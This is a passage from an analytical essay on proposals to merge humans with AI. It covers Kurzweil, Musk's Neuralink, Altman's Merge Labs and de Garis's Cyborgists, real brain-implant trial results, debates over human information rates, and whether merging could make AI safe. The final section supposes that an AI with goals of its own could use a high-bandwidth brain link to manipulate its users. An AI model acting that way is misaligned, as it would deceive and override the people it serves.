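The speed of AI progress is another problem for the Cyborgists. In 2001, de Garis expected the nanotechnology for his implant by about 2030, but doubted that artificial brains would reach human intelligence within 50 years. On that timetable, people could have started to merge decades before there were any artilects to fight over. But AI has advanced much faster than he expected, and his injectable implant still does not exist. Even if everyone agreed to become a cyborg, the dispute over separate machines could reach a crisis before the implant was available.

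## Later proposals to merge with AI and what brain implants can do

Nobody can make the implant de Garis described, but several companies are working on less ambitious ways to connect brains to AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI gradually, through microscopic devices in the brain. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 with a similar long-term aim, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the newer company Merge Labs. Unlike the Cyborgists, who mainly wanted to become gods, Musk and Altman present merging mainly as protection against AI.

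### Becoming more, or keeping up

Kurzweil is the closest of these men to the Cyborgists. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up developing a brain interface. At the announcement he said that the point of being human is to "expand who we are", as Oreskovic reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he had predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of his day. He kept the 2045 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expected people to expand their intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI.

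Like de Garis, Kurzweil (2002) expected the machine part of a cyborg to dominate. In *We Are Becoming Cyborgs*, he estimated that a one-inch cube of nanotube circuitry would be at least a million times as powerful as a brain. By 2040, he thought, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would far exceed the biological part. He still counted the result as part of a "human-machine civilization", because humans, or machines made by humans, would have created it. De Garis concluded from a similar imbalance that the human was effectively dead. Kurzweil's criterion is too easy to meet, because humans would also create the Cosmists' artilects, and even an artilect that exterminated humanity would qualify.

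De Garis and Kurzweil discussed whether the rise of the artilect would be good for humanity in a BBC programme, *Human V2.0*, which de Garis recommended to his readers. He described Kurzweil as the optimist and himself as the pessimist. Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, contrasted them in the same way, placing Kurzweil under "fusion" and de Garis under "replacement". Pearce described de Garis's war as one between artilects and humans, although de Garis expected humans to fight it among themselves. The label "replacement" also leaves out the Cyborgists, who wanted fusion.

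Musk's motive is more defensive. In a 2018 interview with Axios, he said humanity could end up like mountain gorillas and chimpanzees, which survive in small corners of a world that humans dominate. He wanted Neuralink to achieve a "symbiosis" between humans and AI, partly to keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing intelligence.

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so he called a merger "probably our best-case scenario". The Cyborgists who hoped for peace reasoned in much the same way, but they were concerned with a war among humans rather than a conflict between humans and machines. A merger that prevented the conflict Altman feared could still start the war de Garis predicted, if enough people objected to it.

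Altman also wrote that humans might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. The Cosmists' image of humanity as a stepping stone is very similar, but Altman does not mention de Garis. Musk says his idea came from thinking about how slowly people communicate with computers. Although the others' proposals resemble de Garis's, only Kurzweil has a documented connection to him.

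### Nanobots, threads and molecules

In 2002, Kurzweil expected billions of tiny robots to travel through the brain's capillaries by 2030. They would communicate with neurons, each other and the internet, and add virtual connections to the brain's natural ones. In his 2024 book, he still expected such devices in the 2030s and said they would connect the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud.

Musk also leaves most of the computing outside the head. He told Fridman in *Transcript for Elon Musk*, a 2024 podcast interview, that people are already cyborgs with three layers. The limbic system supplies basic drives, the cortex thinks and plans, and phones and computers form a "tertiary layer". He considers the connection to the tertiary layer far too slow. For an AI communicating at trillions of bits a second, he said, dealing with a human at a few bits a second would be "like talking to a tree".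 Neuralink is meant to speed up the connection.

External computing avoids the heat problem of de Garis's implant, because a data centre, unlike a skull, can have a cooling system. But while de Garis's cyborg carries the artilect around, Musk's and Kurzweil's would depend on whoever runs the computers. That dependence fits poorly with Musk's wish to take intelligence out of corporate hands.

To implant Neuralink's device, a surgeon opens the skull and a robot inserts fine threads carrying electrodes into the brain. Subsense hopes to avoid surgery by sending charged nanoparticles in through the nose and controlling them with magnetic coils in a cap. The particles would stimulate neurons or read their activity. Oreskovic reported that Subsense had raised $27 million, was experimenting on mice, and had displayed a non-functional mock-up of the cap.

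Merge Labs intends to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes". It launched in January 2026 with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI gave a practical reason for contributing, which was that brain interfaces would offer anyone a natural way to interact with AI. One possible technique is sonogenetics, which uses genes to make chosen neurons respond to ultrasound. Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* warns that the genes may also become active in the wrong cells, and that timing precision depends on how quickly the added proteins react.

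These methods resemble de Garis's injection more closely than Neuralink's threads do, but the particles and molecules would only carry signals, while his grain of material would do the thinking itself.

### Who would merge, and what would happen to everyone else

None of the later proposals would meet de Garis's condition that everyone change at the same rate. Kurzweil relies on falling prices. In a 2024 interview with *The Guardian*, he compared brain interfaces to mobile phones, which only the rich could afford when they were new and worked badly. Musk would begin with patients and consider healthy people after thousands had used the implants for years with minimal risk. He agreed with Fridman that hundreds of millions of people might have one within a couple of decades, but even 800 million would be only about a tenth of humanity.

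Altman's expectations have become more modest. In 2017 he wanted humans and machines to form "one team" and called for worldwide coordination. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected many people to go on living much as before and "at least some" to decide to "plug in", which would not unite everyone in a single team.

In these forecasts, people who refuse to merge mostly fall behind. Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by the end of the 21st century, people without implants would be unable to participate meaningfully in conversations with those who had them. Musk similarly said that other people would be too slow to follow conversations between Neuralink users. Neither man explains why the people left behind would accept this. De Garis's Terrans attack because they expect to be left behind, so his forecast is more complete on this question, even if it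 is too violent.

Some of the hostility de Garis predicted has already appeared in print. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, argues that even the outcome Altman considers good would mean the extinction of the human species. This could happen without anyone dying, since people could choose to change one by one. It would still be a loss to a Terran who wants humans to continue, even if everyone had chosen it.

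### What implants have done in people

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. A swimming accident had left him paralysed from the neck down. Vance reports in the magazine profile *The Merge* that Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, so the Cyborgists' first motive does exist. Vance also writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", which exaggerates what the device does. The implant reads signals from the part of the brain that controls movement and lets him move a cursor.

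Musk told Fridman he hoped Neuralink would have ten participants by the end of 2024. According to Reuters, it had 12 in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. It had more than 30 by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible for the trial.

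The main systems work in much the same way. A participant tries to move a finger or say a word. The muscles don't respond, but neurons in the motor cortex still fire in a characteristic pattern, which electrodes record. Software trained on that person's patterns then decodes the intended movement or sound. When the output is text, a language model usually corrects it by favouring likely sequences of words.

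*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes a typing system from BrainGate, an academic research consortium. Two participants attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard, and the software needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate. The faster participant typed up to 110 characters a minute, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that an earlier BrainGate system that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90.

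Casey Harrell, who has ALS and received four electrode arrays in a trial at the University of California, Davis, has the longest record of everyday use. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has used the implant independently at home for nearly two years. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's own figures.

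| Trial | Participants | Task | Speed | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, cursor | Several of 21 | Moving and clicking a cursor | Up to just over 10 bits a second | Included in the speed | Tesla North |
| Neuralink, typing | Some participants with ALS | Imagined finger movements | 40 words a minute | Not given | Tesla North |
| BrainGate, typing | 2 | Attempted finger movements | 22 words a minute (faster participant) | 1.6% of words | Brown University |
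| UC Davis, speech | 1 | Attempted speech | 56 words a minute on average | About 1% of words in tests | Constantin; speed from the preprint |

According to the preprint by Nicholas Card and colleagues (2025), the 99% accuracy comes from tests in which Harrell tried to say words shown on a screen. In everyday use, he rated about 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. Conversation is harder to score because only he knows what he meant to say.

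Harrell and Card write in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that Harrell's wife plugs cables into connectors that stick out of his head, and that he spends about five minutes on calibration before he can talk. He can read to his daughter and work as a consultant, and he does everything a normal computer user does, "just slower". He would like the equipment to be portable and wireless.

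Neuralink's implant is already wireless, and the company is working on speech, with a target of 140 words a minute, about the speed of conversation. In September 2026, it released a video of a participant, Kenneth Shock, using his implant to say "I love you" to his partner. The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) called this a milestone, but one phrase in a company video can't show how often the system makes mistakes.

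### From reading signals to adding capacity

All these implants restore something that illness or injury took away. The best cursor result roughly matches what able-bodied people achieve with a mouse, which Neuralink puts at 8 to 10 bits a second. A user who correctly picks one of 1,024 equally likely squares on a screen every second communicates 10 bits a second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimated that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits a second. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests. By the same conversion, Harrell communicates at about 5 bits a second and the faster BrainGate typist at about 2.

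If Zheng and Meister are right, a better implant would help a paralysed person catch up but would not take a healthy person much further. They suggested that Musk might as well use a telephone. Musk told Fridman that Neuralink might reach a million bits a second in five years, which is 100,000 times their estimate. Neuralink's electrodes already record far more than a million bits a second. In a public data-compression challenge in 2024, the company gave the raw output of its 1,024 electrodes as about 200 million bits a second, but most of this is noise or activity unrelated to what the user wants to do. More electrodes can make the decoding more accurate, but they cannot extract decisions that the person has not made.

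Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. Someone walking across uneven ground or catching a ball has to coordinate many muscles continuously, and a count of keystrokes captures very little of this. This is a fair objection to a claim about the whole brain, and it suggests that an implant could control a complex robotic body at more than 10 bits a second. It helps the Cyborgists less, because they mainly want faster and deeper thought, and the low estimate holds up best for deliberate thought.

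Measures of the mind differ so much that de Garis credited a single synapse with the rate Zheng and Meister assign to a whole person. The brain may need an enormous amount of internal processing to make a few good choices, so an implant that added processing could make the choices better but not more frequent. Such an implant would have to take part in the processing, whereas today's implants only read the result.

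The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already doubted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain-computer interfaces would lead to superintelligence. Surgery carries risks of infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes, and a healthy person has much less reason than a patient to accept them. Most of the benefits are available without surgery. The eye can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, which a large visual cortex interprets, and people can use a search engine without an implant. Sending data to the brain faster would help little unless the parts that make sense of it also improved.

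Bostrom also pointed out that brains do not store information in a common format. Each person represents complex ideas in their own way, so a device cannot simply copy a thought from one brain to another or download a skill. The recent trials avoid this problem for movement and speech. Researchers can ask a participant to try to say a known sentence and match the brain signals to it, because the participant and the software use the same language. They have no comparable set of correct answers for decoding a half-formed idea.

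The trials have confirmed some of Bostrom's medical worries and eased others. Musk acknowledged that only about 10% to 15% of the electrodes in Arbaugh's implant were working, though Arbaugh could still control a cursor well. Harrell's system stayed accurate for nearly two years. Bostrom did consider that a brain might learn over time to use a permanent implant, much as an infant learns to use its senses, but he doubted that the gains would be large enough to compete with building AI directly.

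Memory research has come closest to adding to the brain's abilities. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded patterns in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. When they stimulated the region with patterns resembling those recorded when each patient remembered successfully, performance on memory tests improved by about a third. The stimulation helped the patients' brains store memories, but the device stored none itself. A Cyborgist would need an implant that stored and processed information in a form the rest of the brain could use, and no human trial has demonstrated one.

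### Merging as a safety measure

Even if engineers solve these problems, a fast connection to an AI would not give the AI good goals. Musk argues that an AI cannot easily serve people who communicate as slowly as trees, even if it wants to. Greater bandwidth would give it more information about what they want, and he told Fridman that this could "better align collective human will with AI". He did not claim that it was certain to work or a "panacea". But his argument assumes that the AI already wants to please humans. An AI with other goals could use the same information to manipulate them.

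His comparison with the limbic system has the same weakness. He observes that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system yet works largely to satisfy it, and he hopes AI will serve human drives in the same way. The example shows that a more intelligent system can serve a simpler one, but these two parts of the brain evolved together in one body and live or die together. AI and humans have no such history, and connecting them with an implant would not create one.

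A connection that can also stimulate the brain creates a new danger, because it could influence the person using it. Altman's 2017 essay gives an example of such influence, though he offers it as evidence that the merger has already begun. He writes that phones direct people's behavior and that he had become addicted to the internet until he made an effort to resist. He could put his phone down, but an implant that affected what he wanted might weaken his desire to resist it.

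By 2025, Altman no longer relied on merging to make AI safe. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, which he defined as guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then distributing superintelligence widely. Under this plan, people who merged with AI would be connecting to a system that was already safe. Merging might still keep them useful or give them a share of power.

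Defenders of merging can reply that the alternatives are also bad. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, and proposes faster fusion of humans and machines as one way for people to keep some control. Kurzweil quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who similarly wanted direct connections between brains and computers so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence "rather than opposing it". These are good reasons to develop the technology, but they do not establish that it would work as a defence. A government that worried about powerful AI would probably want to monitor powerful implants too.

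Timing is the hardest problem for defenders of merging, because their own forecasts have the AI arriving before the technology to merge with it. Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and nanobots in the brain during the 2030s. Musk suggested in 2024 that a "futuristic cyborg" was 10 to 15 years away, which means 2034 at the earliest. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that high-bandwidth brain interfaces might arrive around 2035. If these dates are roughly right, people will live alongside superhuman AI for years before they can merge with it.

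Altman answers that AI will speed up the research, perhaps fitting a decade of progress into a year or even a month. That could produce better designs very quickly, though people would have to trust AI to design the device meant to protect them from it. AI would do less to shorten the trials, because researchers have to wait five years to learn whether an implant still works, and has done no harm, after five years in the brain.
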